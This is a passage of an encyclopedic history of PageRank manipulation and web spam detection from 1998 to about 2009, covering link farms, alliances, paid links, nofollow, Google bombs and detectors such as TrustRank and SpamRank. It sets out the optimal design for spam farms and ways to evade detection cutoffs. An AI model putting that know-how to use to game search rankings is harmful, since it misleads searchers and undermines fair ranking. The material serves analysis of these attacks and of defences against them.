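Bianchini, Gori and Scarselli (2005), in *Inside PageRank*, independently proved the same maximum and showed that PageRank has a defense against small operators. The total score of any group of pages can't exceed 1/N for each page in the group plus the score that comes in through links from outside, so a handful of pages with few outside links can't score highly however their owner arranges them. But each added page raises that limit, and pages cost very little, so the defense is weak against an owner who makes many of them.

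Bianchini and colleagues also found that a site's total score goes up if its owner splits one long page into several short ones. It goes down when a page links to other people's sites, especially if that page has a high score, because a surfer who leaves may not come back. This gave spammers a reason to keep the surfer inside the farm, but it also gave honest site owners a reason to link less to other sites, and PageRank depended on people linking freely to pages they thought good. The researchers noted that some web designers had already built sites with large numbers of internal links to improve their PageRank, probably without knowing the theory.

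PageRank was only one part of Google's secret ranking formula, so link farm operators could work out how much PageRank a farm would add to a page, but not how far the page would rise in the search results.

### Hijacked links

In the formula, λ stands for hijacked links, which a spammer obtains on pages he doesn't control. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina mention web directories and unmoderated bulletin boards as places to get them. They count such links as equivalent to λN/(1 − c) extra boosting pages, because the links add cλ to the numerator and each extra page adds c(1 − c)/N.

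If a page scores 1,000/N and has ten links, each link carries 100/N. One of those links to the camera shop is worth about 667 boosting pages (100/0.15) and raises the shop's score by about 306/N. In July 1996, Yahoo's home page would have passed on 100/N through each of 65 links.

Hijacked links also help crawlers find the farm. A crawler might never find a farm that nobody links to, and the farm would then do nothing for the target. One hijacked link to the target is enough to lead a crawler to the whole farm, because the crawler then follows the target's links to the boosting pages. According to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, search engines usually crawled every domain in the registrars' databases. A spammer without a hijacked link could therefore put each boosting page on its own domain, but he would have to pay a registration fee for each one.

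### Alliances of farms

The links back to the boosting pages return the surfer to the target, but they also leave a lot of score on the boosting pages, where it doesn't help the spammer because nobody is supposed to visit them. A farm of 1,001 pages with no outside links has a total score of 1,001/N, of which the target has 460/N and the boosting pages share 541/N. Random jumps alone would give the boosting pages 150/N, so the links back add the other 391/N.

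If the target could link to itself, it would keep that 391/N and score 851/N, as Bianchini and colleagues calculated. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina ruled out such self-links in their model, but two spammers can get the same effect by cooperating. Each removes the links from his target to his boosting pages and links to the other's target instead. A surfer who reaches either target then goes back and forth between the two until boredom sets in. If the farms have k and m boosting pages, the first target's score is

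(ck + c²m) / [(1 + c)N] + 1/N

With 1,000 boosting pages in each farm, the alliance raises each target's score from 460/N to 851/N. The two farms' combined PageRank stays at 2,002/N, because each target's gain of 391/N is matched by an equal total loss across its own boosting pages.

When the farms differ in size, both targets still gain, but the smaller farm's target gains more. If a farm of 1,000 boosting pages joins one of 10,000, its target's score rises from 460/N to about 4,366/N, while the larger farm's target rises from 4,595/N to about 4,986/N. The larger farm's owner might reasonably ask for money, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina mention financial agreements between a "client" and a "service provider". They also looked at a cruder arrangement, in which every boosting page links to both targets. This only averages the two scores, so the larger farm's target ends up with a lower score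 than it had alone.

They extended the analysis to ten farms with between 1,000 and 10,000 boosting pages. If every target links to all the others, all ten get a higher PageRank than they would alone. By their formula, the smallest farm's target rises from 460/N to about 4,150/N, and the largest one's from 4,595/N to about 5,200/N. If the targets form a ring instead, each linking to just one other, the largest farm gives away more PageRank than it gets back and its target drops to about 4,320/N, so its owner would do better to leave. The break-even point for that farm is 9,091 boosting pages.

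Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina counted 1,606 ways to link the targets of four farms without lowering the targets' total score. They computed the scores for each one, with 100 boosting pages per farm, and found that a single target could score anywhere from 32/N to 165/N. Allied spammers could therefore divide the total almost as they pleased, and anyone trying to recognize an alliance by its shape had many shapes to look for.

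Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina defended publishing the best design for a spam farm by saying that spammers already used all these techniques widely. They said they had only quantified the techniques.

### Fake identities and trusted pages

In any system that scores people by what others say about them, such as a file-sharing network that rates its users, one person can register under many names and have them vouch for each other. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, and link farms are one example. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric system can be safe from such attacks. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on the pages' names. Uniform PageRank is symmetric, and changing the damping factor or the details of the calculation wouldn't protect it.

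Farach-Colton and colleagues give a short argument for a closely related result. Suppose a spammer copies the entire web, page for page and link for link, with every link in the copy pointing within the copy. There is no basis in the links for scoring one web above the other, so the copy receives half of the total score without the spammer taking over or paying for any existing page. Nobody could do this in practice, but a link farm does the same thing on a smaller scale.

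To counter link farms, the search company can choose in advance one or more trusted pages that spammers can't take over, and have the bored surfer always return to those. In the formula for the link farm, the term (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N came entirely from random jumps landing on the farm. If the jumps go only to trusted pages, that term vanishes and the target's score is cλ/(1 − c²). With no hijacked links, the score is zero regardless of the farm's size.

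This is the personalized PageRank of 1998, and Farach-Colton and colleagues proved a precise version of its inventors' claim that it was immune to manipulation. If a spammer takes over pages with a combined score of x, all of his pages, old and new, can end up with a combined score of at most about x/(1 − c), or 6.7 times x at the usual setting of c. He can multiply the score he has acquired, but he can't create score just by adding new pages. The immunity claim was therefore right about link farms, but it didn't cover bought or stolen links, as the inventors acknowledged right after making it in their 1998 report.

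The protection has a drawback that the same researchers call distortion. If the surfer always restarts from one page, that page receives at least 15% of all the score on the web, whether or not it deserves it, and the pages it links to also score highly. In the 1998 tests, Netscape's home page and McCarthy's each came top of the ranking that restarted from it, followed by the pages it linked to. Farach-Colton and colleagues propose repeating the calculation from several trusted pages far apart on the web, giving each page the lowest of its scores, and rescaling the results so that they still total 1. A page that scores highly only because it is near one trusted page then loses its advantage. Using more trusted pages weakens the guarantee against spam, by a factor of about 30 for ten pages, and the accuracy result assumes that a random surfer gets around the whole web fairly quickly.

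Someone also has to choose the trusted pages, which takes the human judgment that a formula based on links was supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers used this approach anyway in a method called TrustRank.

### What working spammers did

Search Engine Roundtable's trade article *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques* (2005) disputed the theory in Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's report, though its writer had stopped after two pages and promised to read the rest. The article argued that good link spammers did not interconnect their pages, "at least not nowadays", or target pages with high PageRank, but got links from as many pages as possible.

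The first complaint is partly a misunderstanding, since the best farm has no links among its boosting pages. Adalı and colleagues, who presented an early version of their work at a workshop that May, reached the same conclusion for attackers who control only their own pages and want to raise a page belonging to somebody else. They proved that the best attack is for every attacker to link straight to that page and nowhere else, and that this is best for both the page's score and its position in the ranking. (The two can differ, because an attack might raise a third page even more.) Their formulas show how much interlinking lowers the target's score. The table gives this score for 1,000 boosting pages and c = 0.85, with Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's two designs at the bottom for comparison.

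| How the farm's pages link | Target's score |
|---|---|
| Every boosting page links to the target and to all the others | 1/N |
| Each boosting page links to the target and to the next one in a circle | 111/N |
| Each boosting page links to the target, and all but one also link to that one | 118/N |
| Each boosting page links only to the target | 128/N |
| The same, and the target links back | 460/N |
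| The same number of boosting pages, allied with an equal farm | 851/N |

A link farm in which every page links to every other does almost nothing to raise its target's PageRank. In a farm of about a thousand pages, each boosting page splits its score among all the others, so the target ends up with about the same score as an average page.

The complaint has some force against the last two rows, because both need the target to link into a structure that a search company can look for. A spammer who leaves out those links gives up more than two-thirds of the score in the fifth row. But Adalı and colleagues point out that his boosting pages then have no visible association with each other, which makes it hard to prove that anyone organized them. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina expected spammers to depart from the best design to avoid detection, but only slightly, because every departure lowers the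 score.

The objection about gathering links anywhere is more serious. A link from a forum page with an average score of 1/N and twenty links carries 0.05/N, a third of what a boosting page contributes, so 3,000 such links would equal a farm of 1,000 pages. The spammer doesn't have to register or host the forums, can choose the anchor text, and gets links from sites with nothing else in common. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina included such links in their model but treated λ, the score they contribute, as largely outside the spammer's control, which Adalı and colleagues call a significant limitation. If the trade writer was right, good spammers spent their time raising λ.

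Large farms certainly existed. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina ran a detection method on AltaVista's full August 2003 index, and it flagged about 25,000 of the 31 million sites. They report that around 95% of the flagged sites were the targets of very large farms. The method looked for pages boosted in this way, so it can't measure how much link spam took other forms. The blog post is one writer's impression of the trade almost two years later, and by then the better spammers may well have switched to other methods.

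## The public PageRank score and the trade in links, 2000–2016

A spammer who collects links from other people's pages gains most from links on pages with a high PageRank. Until 2000, only Google knew which pages those were. That year it released a toolbar for Internet Explorer with an optional PageRank meter, which showed a green bar and a score from 0 to 10 for the current page. Danny Sullivan wrote in Search Engine Land's *RIP Google PageRank score* that most users never turned the meter on, but search optimizers did. Google kept its ranking formula secret, but it had given a proxy metric used in that formula to the people with the most to gain from raising it.

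### What the score showed and what it left out

The toolbar showed a rescaled version of PageRank. *Predicting Fame and Fortune* (Upstill, Craswell and Hawking, 2003) compared the toolbar scores of 5,370 home pages of companies on US stock exchanges with the number of links that Fast, a rival search engine, had found to each page. PageRank is so unevenly distributed that almost every page would have scored 0 or 1 on a linear scale, but these pages averaged 5.3, so Google had evidently stretched the scale. The scores had a correlation of 0.767 with the logarithm of the link count. The median company had 319 links, but the median among companies that scored 6 was 1,168, which suggests that each extra point stood for several times as many links. Two pages that both scored 6 could therefore differ widely in PageRank.

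A zero looked the same on the meter whether Google's crawler had missed the page or Google had penalized it. Scores also fell as a visitor moved deeper into a site, because other people mostly link to the front page. Apple's home page scored 10 and its page for a PowerBook laptop scored 7, but a reader could learn very little about the laptop from that difference.

The scores were also out of date. Matt Cutts, a Google engineer who answered site owners' questions on his blog, explained in *More info on PageRank* that Google computed PageRank continuously and far more finely than the toolbar showed, but released new scores only every three or four months. By then the new values had already affected the search results, so an owner whose score went up could not expect his ranking to improve as a result. In *What's an update?*, Cutts said Google deliberately slowed the releases when too many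 optimizers were suffering from "B.O." (backlink obsession). In 2006 he reminded his readers that PageRank was one of more than 100 ranking factors, and one reader asked him to name the rest.

Google also tried to stop people from collecting scores in bulk. Willison (2005), in *Dissecting the Google Firefox Toolbar*, found that each request for a score had to include a code calculated by the toolbar. The instructions for calculating the code were in the toolbar's files and began with the words "Mining PageRank is AGAINST". Other companies' tools kept fetching the scores until 2016.

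Spam pages could get high scores. Upstill and colleagues looked at 280 pages that linked to a search optimization company, most of them nearly empty and built to channel visitors and PageRank to its customers. Those that scored 6 had a median of 44 incoming links, compared with 1,168 for ordinary companies with the same score. The gap could be partly an artifact, because Google may already have removed the worst pages and the search engine Fast may have missed many of the links to the others. But the spam pages that remained in Google's index did not score lower than their link counts would predict.

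### SearchKing and the price of a link

The toolbar showed a PageRank score that both buyers and sellers of links could check. In 2002 SearchKing, an Oklahoma City company run by Bob Massa, launched the PR Ad Network, which placed clients' text advertisements on other people's highly ranked pages. The advertisements contained links, so clients paid for PageRank as well as visitors. Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case* reports that the network used the toolbar score to judge a site's value to advertisers and set its prices accordingly. The network also competed with Google's advertising business.

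SearchKing's site had scored 7 since February 2001. Massa told InternetNews that its score fell to 4 within 30 days of the network's launch (*Search Engine Marketer, Ad Network Sues Google*). The scores of sites in the network fell too. The cut was severe because each point on the scale stood for several times as many links. SearchKing sued Google in federal court for unfair competition and interference with its contracts, seeking more than $75,000 and an order restoring the scores. Massa denied running a link farm and said that few link farmers would pay for a federal lawsuit.

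Google admitted that it had deliberately lowered the score below what its normal algorithm would have given. It said that selling advertising on highly ranked sites undermined the integrity of PageRank. On 13 January 2003 the court refused to order Google to restore the scores. The lawyer Martin Samson reports in *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc* that the judge held that a PageRank is an opinion about a site's significance, and that the First Amendment protects such an opinion unless it is provably false. She found that the score was not provably false, despite Google's admission. She added that Google owed no site a particular score, or even a place in its results.

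Google restored SearchKing's score in November 2002, but the company continued its lawsuit "as a matter of principle". The court dismissed the case on 27 May 2003. *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* quotes the final opinion as giving the rankings "full constitutional protection". A San Francisco judge later used similar reasoning to dismiss a suit by the owner of CoastNews, who wanted about $5 million because Google ranked his site too low, according to ABA Journal's *Google wins SLAPP motion, has constitutional right to list search results*.

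The court described PageRank as a site's significance "as it corresponds to a search query". Search Engine Watch pointed out that this confuses PageRank with a page's position in the results. A page's PageRank is the same for every query. Princeton CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing* (2003) found it odd to call the rankings opinions when a computer produces them and they need not reflect any person's judgment. This objection to the ruling is fair in general but weaker in this case, because people at Google had decided to lower SearchKing's score.

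After this episode, buyers could no longer assume that a toolbar score came from the formula, because Google could edit it to punish a seller, with a court's approval. Sullivan says the link trade continued anyway, with networks operating in secret or claiming that Google couldn't find them, and new ones replacing those that closed.

### Links on other people's pages

Site owners without money could use a link exchange, in which two owners each add a link to the other's site. If the camera shop and a tripod maker both have pages that score 10/N and carry nine links, each page has ten links after the swap and passes about 0.85/N to the other. The pages they already linked to each receive a tenth less. Directories were harder to classify. A directory that charges for a listing is also selling a link, even if its owner describes the fee as payment for an editor's time. SearchKing called the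 sites it hosted "a network of small independent niche directories", while some search engines regarded them as a link farm.

Spammers got their cheapest links by posting on pages where any visitor could write, such as guestbooks and blog comments. They also exploited referrer lists, on which some sites publish the addresses their visitors came from. A program can give any address, so spammers could add their own sites to these lists. They didn't need anyone to read the comments or click the links. eWeek's *Can Comment Spam Be Stopped?* quotes the blogger and programmer Dave Winer as saying, "Comment spammers want the PageRank." The article's writer had largely stopped spam on his own blog by making commenters type the text from a distorted picture, a test that programs of the time usually failed.

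### Nofollow

On 18 January 2005 Google announced a remedy in *Preventing comment spam* (2005), a post by Cutts and Jason Shellen, who managed Google's Blogger service. When a visitor leaves a comment containing a link, the blog's software adds a label, rel="nofollow", to the link's code. The link looks and works the same for readers, but when Google's crawler finds the label, Google gives the linked page no credit for that link. Google doesn't count the link against the page either, so nobody can harm a competitor by posting links to their site in comments.

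The plan depended on software makers, because most bloggers would never edit the code themselves. Google's first list included ten of them, among them LiveJournal, WordPress, Six Apart and Flickr, and more than a dozen others soon followed, including AOL Journals and Drupal. BetaNews' *Google Pushes Fix for Comment Spam* (2005) reported that Google's rivals MSN and Yahoo were also involved. Their support mattered because a link that one search engine ignored could still raise a site's ranking in another.

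A spammer's link on a blog that used the label did nothing for his Google rankings. But posting comments by program took almost no effort, so he had little reason to check for the label first. The programmer Mark Pilgrim predicted before the launch that spammers would keep posting everywhere in the hope of finding an unprotected page. Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, repeated the prediction but was more optimistic, provided the big blog and wiki makers took part.

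They did take part, and Pilgrim still seems to have been right. Sullivan wrote in 2016 that nofollow hadn't ended link spam, but had taken pressure off Google by persuading some people that the company was trying. In 2019 Google closed the comments on its own blog, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) took this as a sign that the label had not made comments any more useful. Both are trade journalists' impressions, without a count of comment spam before and after, and the problem might have grown faster without the label. Nofollow also hurt honest commenters, because the software marked every link that visitors left, so a useful link in a thoughtful comment stopped counting too.

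### Steering PageRank inside a site

Site owners soon found a use for nofollow on their own links. PageRank divides a page's score equally among its links, and Google at first left nofollow links out of the division. Cutts, in *PageRank sculpting*, gives the example of a page with ten points of PageRank and ten links, setting aside the damping factor. If the owner labels five of the links, then:

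under the original rule, each remaining link passes 10 ÷ 5 = 2 points

under the later rule, each remaining link passes 10 ÷ 10 = 1 point

Suppose five of the links on the camera shop's home page go to lenses and five go to pages such as the login page and delivery terms. Under the original rule, the owner could double what each lens page received from the home page by labeling the other five links. Optimizers called this PageRank sculpting. Under the later rule, each lens page gets one point whether or not he labels the other links, and if he does, their five points disappear.

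Google changed the rule in 2008 or earlier but didn't explain it until June 2009, when someone asked Cutts about it at a conference for optimizers. He said that Google's staff had noticed sites cutting off sections with good material, such as user forums. He also said they had expected people who ran tests to notice the change, but nobody did, and that larger changes to Google's treatment of links had gone unnoticed too. Optimizers had therefore spent more than a year selling and applying a technique that no longer worked.

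Many were angry. *The Only Google-Thing Evaporating is Our Trust*, by the marketing agency aimClear, accused Google of giving out misleading information after making the change. A reader of Cutts's post made a sharper objection, asking why Google hadn't told owners that hiding their forums no longer helped if it wanted them to stop. Others complained that nofollow links in blog comments now used up PageRank that could have gone to the blog's own pages. Cutts replied that PageRank had worked this way before nofollow existed. He was right about the arithmetic, but it gave bloggers who cared about PageRank a reason to close their comments, even though Cutts advised against closing them.

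### Google bombs

Some people manipulated links for reasons other than raising their own rankings. A Google bomb is a campaign in which many people link to a page with the same anchor text so that the page ranks high for those words. The first, according to Adalı and colleagues, used the phrase "talentless hack", and a later one used "French Military Victories". The best-known, the "miserable failure" campaign of late 2003, targeted George W. Bush's official biography.

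The biography already had plenty of PageRank from ordinary links, and the bloggers' anchor text supplied words the page lacked. Few people had used "miserable failure" as anchor text before, and this lack of competition helps explain why small campaigns could succeed. The phrase didn't have to be rare, though, since a bomb for "weapons of mass destruction" succeeded in 2003, when those words were constantly in the news.

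Adalı and colleagues proved that attackers do best when each links straight to the target and not to one another. Their theorem fits this sort of campaign well, because bloggers who have never met will produce that pattern without planning it. They also found that attackers who want to avoid linking directly to the target should all link to the same intermediate page, which passes their PageRank on. But the theorem covers only PageRank and holds every other factor constant. An indirect attack would have been useless for "miserable failure", because anchor text describes only the page the link points to, which would have been the intermediate page.

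It is hard to count the participants in such a campaign. Tatum (2005) studied two Google bombs as a form of social movement. Search Engine Watch's *Looking At Google Bombs, But Not Very Well* (2005) criticized his analysis of 2,690 links to the Bush biography, 43% of which came from .gov sites. Government offices presumably linked to the biography for ordinary reasons, not to label Bush a failure, so the total is a poor measure of the bomb's size.

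According to Seonio, a vendor's page that cites the *New York Times*, Google changed its algorithm in January 2007 so that searches for the famous Google bombs brought up articles about them instead of the original targets. Ignoring anchor text altogether would have been an awkward solution, since it also helped Google with ordinary searches.

### How the score disappeared

Google withdrew the public score slowly. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Fully Turns Off Feed To Toolbar PageRank* recounts that Google asked site owners in 2007 what they would think of losing the score, and removed it from the tools it offered them in 2009. Google closed its Directory, which also displayed scores, in 2010 and discontinued its Firefox toolbar in 2011. Chrome never had the toolbar. In 2013 Google updated the scores after a ten-month gap, and Sullivan knew of no later update. Google confirmed the removal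 in March 2016, and the last feed stopped on 15 April, according to Schwartz's *Google Toolbar PageRank officially goes dark* (2016). Google continued to use PageRank internally.

Google's reasons are less clear than the dates. In the video *Why aren't the Google Toolbar PageRank values updated more often?*, someone asked Cutts whether the missing updates were meant to stop the trade in links. He talked about keeping people from getting "a little obsessed". But in 2013 he also said Google would probably never remove the score. Chrome's success had left the toolbar with few users by then, so Google lost little by removing the score.

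### What publication added

Sullivan blames the visible score for the link trade, comment spam and the emails begging for links that site owners still receive. He is probably right about part of the trade. Link buyers have to judge individual pages, and the toolbar let them do so in a second, using a number that carried Google's authority. SearchKing based its prices on that number. Without the score, buyers could have got free link counts from Fast or Google, but these were a poor guide to individual pages. In 2003 the chip maker ESS Technology had more than 22,000 links and a score of 3, while Janus Hotels had 64 links and a score of 7.

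Most other link schemes required only knowing that Google counted links. Its founders had published this in 1998, when they already expected some people to pay for links. Google bombers didn't need the public PageRank score. Comment spammers used programs to post on any page that would accept a link, so they had little need to know each page's score, although some may have started because they wanted to raise their own.

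It is hard to tell from the timing how much the public score contributed to the link trade, because the toolbar came out just as Google was becoming the most important search engine, and demand for links would have grown in those years anyway. As Sullivan acknowledges, link selling also continued after Google stopped publishing the score, with buyers turning to other companies' estimates of a page's authority. The trade could therefore run without Google's number once it had customers and sellers, but it might not have grown as large or as quickly if Google had never published one.

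## How researchers learned to detect link farms and spam pages, 2004–2008

Search companies employed people to look for spam pages, then stopped crawling the pages they found and dropped their text from the index. Manual review was slow and expensive, and spammers could generate pages far faster than anyone could check them. From 2004 on, researchers, some of them at Yahoo and Microsoft, published methods that extended a few human judgments to millions of pages or tried to detect spam without any.

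### Trust from a few vetted sites

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, started from the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, because people who write useful pages have little reason to send readers to pages made to mislead a search engine. If someone checks a small set of sites, called seeds, and confirms that they are good, then the sites the seeds link to are probably good too. The sites one link further out are also probably good, but this is less certain.

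TrustRank turns this into a score by passing trust along links as PageRank does. Splitting a site's trust among its links makes sense here, the researchers argued, because people choose links less carefully when they put hundreds on a page. The only change to the formula is where the random jumps land:

t = cT′t + (1 − c)d

Here t is the list of trust scores and T′ is the table of links from the PageRank formula. The list d contains 1/178 for each of the 178 seeds and zero for every other site, so a bored surfer always restarts at a seed. This is the personalized PageRank of 1998, as the TrustRank paper acknowledges. The paper added a way to choose the seeds and a test on real spam.

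A seed is most useful if its links lead to many other sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues took AltaVista's index from August 2003, grouped its pages into 31 million sites, reversed every link and ran PageRank. This gives a high score to sites from which a surfer can reach much of the web. The top of the list was full of spam, because some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory to make their sites look like good hubs or to attract links. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites and kept the roughly 7,900 that appeared in at least one major web directory. They examined the first 1,250 of these by hand and kept 178, all run by an identifiable institution such as a government body, a university or a company.

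To test the scores, they sorted all the sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 buckets, each holding 5% of the total PageRank. The first bucket had 86 sites and the last had 5 million. Gyöngyi, who had learned how search companies' experts identified spam by watching them, judged 50 sites from each bucket. Of these 1,000 sites, 613 were good, 135 were spam, and the rest were unusable, often because they no longer existed. Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second PageRank bucket were spam, as were half of those in the ninth and tenth. When the researchers sorted the sites by trust instead, into buckets of the same sizes, the top five contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank bucket fell seven buckets on average.

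TrustRank was much less effective outside the top buckets. If a search engine accepted only sites in the top ten buckets, 86% of the sample sites it accepted would be good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and it would reject 45% of the good sites. Each bucket's percentage is also based on only a few dozen sites that one person judged. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they got no trust however good they were. PageRank already put those sites at the bottom, so TrustRank could hardly lower their rankings further.

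### Links from trusted sites

TrustRank makes a link farm's own pages worthless, so a spammer needs links from sites that have some trust. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe how spammers can post links on the message boards of good sites or build a honey pot. A honey pot is a set of pages that offers something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation, but also contains hidden links to spam. When people link to the documentation, their links pass trust to the spam.

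The formula shows how valuable a link from a seed would be. Each seed has at least 0.15/178 of all the trust, or about 26,000/N when N is 31 million sites. If the seed links to 100 sites, each link passes on about 260/N, roughly as much as 1,700 boosting pages contribute under ordinary PageRank. A spammer who knew the seeds would have a short list of sites to target, and the paper explained what kind of site to look for. Site owners were reading the paper by March 2004, when a member of the forum WebmasterWorld called vitaplease summarized it in a thread titled *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, five months before the researchers presented it at a conference.

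At a 2005 workshop whose proceedings Davison edited, Mishne, Carmel and Lempel proposed a way to detect spam links in blog comments. They compared the words in a blog post with the words in each comment and in the page the comment linked to, because a spammer usually connects pages that have nothing to do with each other, such as a personal diary and a pornographic site. Their measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is larger when two texts use words at more different rates:

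divergence = the sum, over all words, of p(word in comment) × log [p(word in comment) ÷ p(word in post)]

Here p is the estimated probability of each word in the text, adjusted using word frequencies from across the web. The program then fits two overlapping bell curves to the divergences of all the comments on a post, and treats a comment as spam if it more likely belongs to the curve with the higher divergences. The method needs no training examples, and Mishne and colleagues called their first results promising. A spammer could copy words from the post into his comment, but the page he linked to would still be about something else. The method might also mistake an honest reader's off-topic comment for spam.

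### Tracing PageRank to its sources

Another approach was to work out where a page's PageRank came from. This is possible because PageRank is an average:

PageRank of a page = (1/N) × (the sum, over all pages v, of the score it would have if the bored surfer always restarted from v)

Each term in the sum shows how much one page v contributes. Benczúr, Csalogány, Sarlós and Uher, four Hungarian researchers, used this in SpamRank, a detector that needs no human judgments, which they presented at the same 2005 workshop. It has three steps:

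1. **Find each page's supporters.** The program sends 1,000 random surfers out from every page and stops each one after a random number of clicks. A page's supporters are the pages whose surfers end up on it.
2. **Look for unnatural sets of supporters.** For each page with at least 1,000 supporters, the program sorts the supporters into buckets by PageRank, with each bucket's limits 30% lower than the last. On the web as a whole, pages become more numerous at a steady rate as PageRank falls, so the logarithm of the bucket sizes should rise in a straight line. If the correlation with a straight line is below 0.85, the program penalizes all of that page's supporters, and the penalty grows with the shortfall.
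3. **Find the pages that benefit.** The program runs PageRank again, but the surfer restarts only from penalized pages, most often from those with the largest penalties. Pages that score highly this time are the ones that the suspicious pages boost.

The camera shop's farm of 1,000 boosting pages would fail the second step badly, because the pages all have the same PageRank, about 0.54/N, and so fall into one bucket instead of forming a line.

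Benczúr and colleagues tried SpamRank on 31.2 million pages from the German .de domain. It gave a high spam ranking to a page from a site offering logos and tones for mobile phones. The site looked innocent, but many of its incoming links came from spam messages in guestbooks. SpamRank also penalized pages that were just popular with blogs and mailing lists, including one on the German site Golem. People found these judgments hard too. When the researchers compared their own labels on 100 pages, their agreement score was 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about pages that earned commissions by sending visitors to shops, and about some groups of pages that linked to one another.

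In 2006 Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, with colleagues at Yahoo, proposed a measure called spam mass. It also uses the contributions of individual pages, but relies on a core of pages known to be good. A search company runs PageRank twice, once as usual and once with random jumps only to the core. The second run estimates how much of each page's PageRank comes from good pages, and whatever is left over is the page's spam mass. As a share of the page's score, this is:

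share = (PageRank − the part that comes from the good core) ÷ PageRank

If the camera shop has 1,000 boosting pages and no links from elsewhere, its score is 460/N and none of it comes from the core, so the share from outside the core is 1. If the owner then gets one hijacked link from a good page, and the link passes on 100/N, all from the core, the shop's score rises by 306/N to 766/N and the share falls to 460/766, or 0.60. The hijacked link makes the shop both rank higher and look less like spam. A second such link would raise the score to 1,072/N and reduce the share to 0.43.

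The search company has to choose a cutoff. If it flags pages with a share above 0.9, the shop escapes with one hijacked link. A cutoff of 0.5 would catch the shop with one hijacked link but not with two. It would also catch more honest pages, because a good page in a country or language that the core covers poorly can have a high share too. If the company chooses a high cutoff to protect those pages, spam mass works best against very large farms with little outside support. With 10,000 boosting pages and one hijacked link, for example, the share is 0.94, which is above the 0.9 cutoff.

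### Farms that look natural

Once researchers publish a detector, spammers have another score to satisfy. For example, a spammer who knew that the cutoff for spam mass was 0.9 could work out that one hijacked link worth 100/N would let him run about 6,000 boosting pages without crossing it. He would then stop at that number or get another link so that he could add more pages.

Benczúr and colleagues admitted that a spammer could fool SpamRank by building a farm with the PageRank distribution it looks for, and they recommended combining many signals. In *Web Spam Detection*, Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues thought it clear that spammers could build farms with the same statistical properties as normal pages, which would defeat any detector that looked only at the pattern of links. In 2007, Du, Shi and Zhao worked out how a spammer could build the most effective farm while limiting its design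 to disguise it.

However, disguising a farm makes it less effective, because the most efficient farm has every boosting page link only to the target. Suppose the camera shop's owner makes the farm less obvious by adding a link from each boosting page to an unrelated, reputable site. Half the score those pages pass on now goes to other sites, and if none of it comes back, the shop's score falls from 460/N to about 100/N. The owner would need about 4,600 boosting pages to get back to 460/N. SpamRank depended on this kind of tradeoff, because its designers assumed that spammers have limited budgets and won't copy parts of the web's structure that don't help the target. Needing more pages might deter a spammer who pays for hosting and domain names, but one who uses a program to generate free pages may not care much.

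Zhou and Pei (2009), in *Link spam target detection using page farms*, based two spam measures on the set of pages that contribute most of a target page's PageRank. They reported that these measures had better precision and recall than the earlier detectors SpamRank and spam mass. They tested them on existing pages, whose makers had not had a chance to adapt to the new measures.

### Statistical signs of machine-made pages

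Other researchers looked beyond the pattern of links for signs of spam. In 2004, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork proposed in *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* that pages made by a program differ statistically from the rest of the web. They looked for outliers in properties such as links, text and how often pages changed. Good signs of spam included long host names with many dashes, dots and digits, nearly identical word counts across a site's pages, and text that changed heavily from one visit to the next.

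The host names were long because many search engines gave extra weight to words in a web address. Gyöngyi and colleagues give the example of buy-canon-rebel-300d-lens-case.camerasx.com. They argue that if thousands of names like this lead to the same network address, far more than an honest camera shop would need, the site's owner is trying to mislead search engines.

Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, concentrated on the words. They drew a random sample of 17,168 English pages from a crawl by Microsoft's MSN Search, labeled each one by hand and found that 2,364 were spam. Then they looked for measurable differences between the two groups:

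- **Long titles.** Pages with 24 or more words in the title were more likely to be spam than not, but only 1.2% of pages had titles that long.
- **Long words.** Half the pages with an average word length of eight letters were spam, and so was every sampled page with an average of ten. Spammers ran words together, as in "freepictures", to match queries typed without spaces.
- **Repetition.** A compression program stores repeated text as a reference to the first copy, so repetitive pages shrink more. Among pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam.
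- **Unlikely phrases.** The researchers measured how common each page's three-word sequences were on the web. Spam was more frequent at both extremes, probably because some spam repeats itself and some consists of random words that nobody would put together.

None of these signs was good enough alone. Compression did best, but it found only 28% of the spam and misclassified 12% of all pages. Ntoulas and colleagues therefore combined the signs in a decision tree, a flow chart, built by a program from labeled examples, that tests one feature at each step. They improved it by training ten trees in turn, giving more weight each time to the pages earlier trees had misclassified, and combining their votes. They always tested the trees on pages not used in training.

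The combined classifier found 86.2% of the spam, and 91.1% of the pages it flagged were spam. It missed 327 spam pages and wrongly flagged 199 good ones, which was 1.3% of the good pages. At that rate, a search engine with a billion English pages and the same proportion of spam would wrongly flag about 12 million good pages.

The researchers knew spammers could get past some of these tests, for instance by adding common words to meaningless text. They hoped it would be hard to fool all the tests at once, and expected to have to update the classifier. "Victory does not require perfection", they wrote, only enough detection to make spam unprofitable. If the classifier caught 86% of a spammer's pages, he would need about seven times as many pages to keep the same number in the index. But pages made from one template tend to pass or fail together, so a spammer who found a template that passed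 could use it for a million pages.

Copied text is a more serious problem for this kind of classifier, because a page of normal human writing has a normal compression ratio and normal phrases. Some spammers assembled pages from pieces of other people's text. In 2005, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork responded with a method that looked for phrases that also appeared on many other pages. According to Becchetti and colleagues, a spammer could cheaply copy an entire website and change only a few links on each page to point to his target. They expected link farms to be harder to adapt, since a farm spanning several domains costs money to build and reorganize.

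### How much of the web was spam

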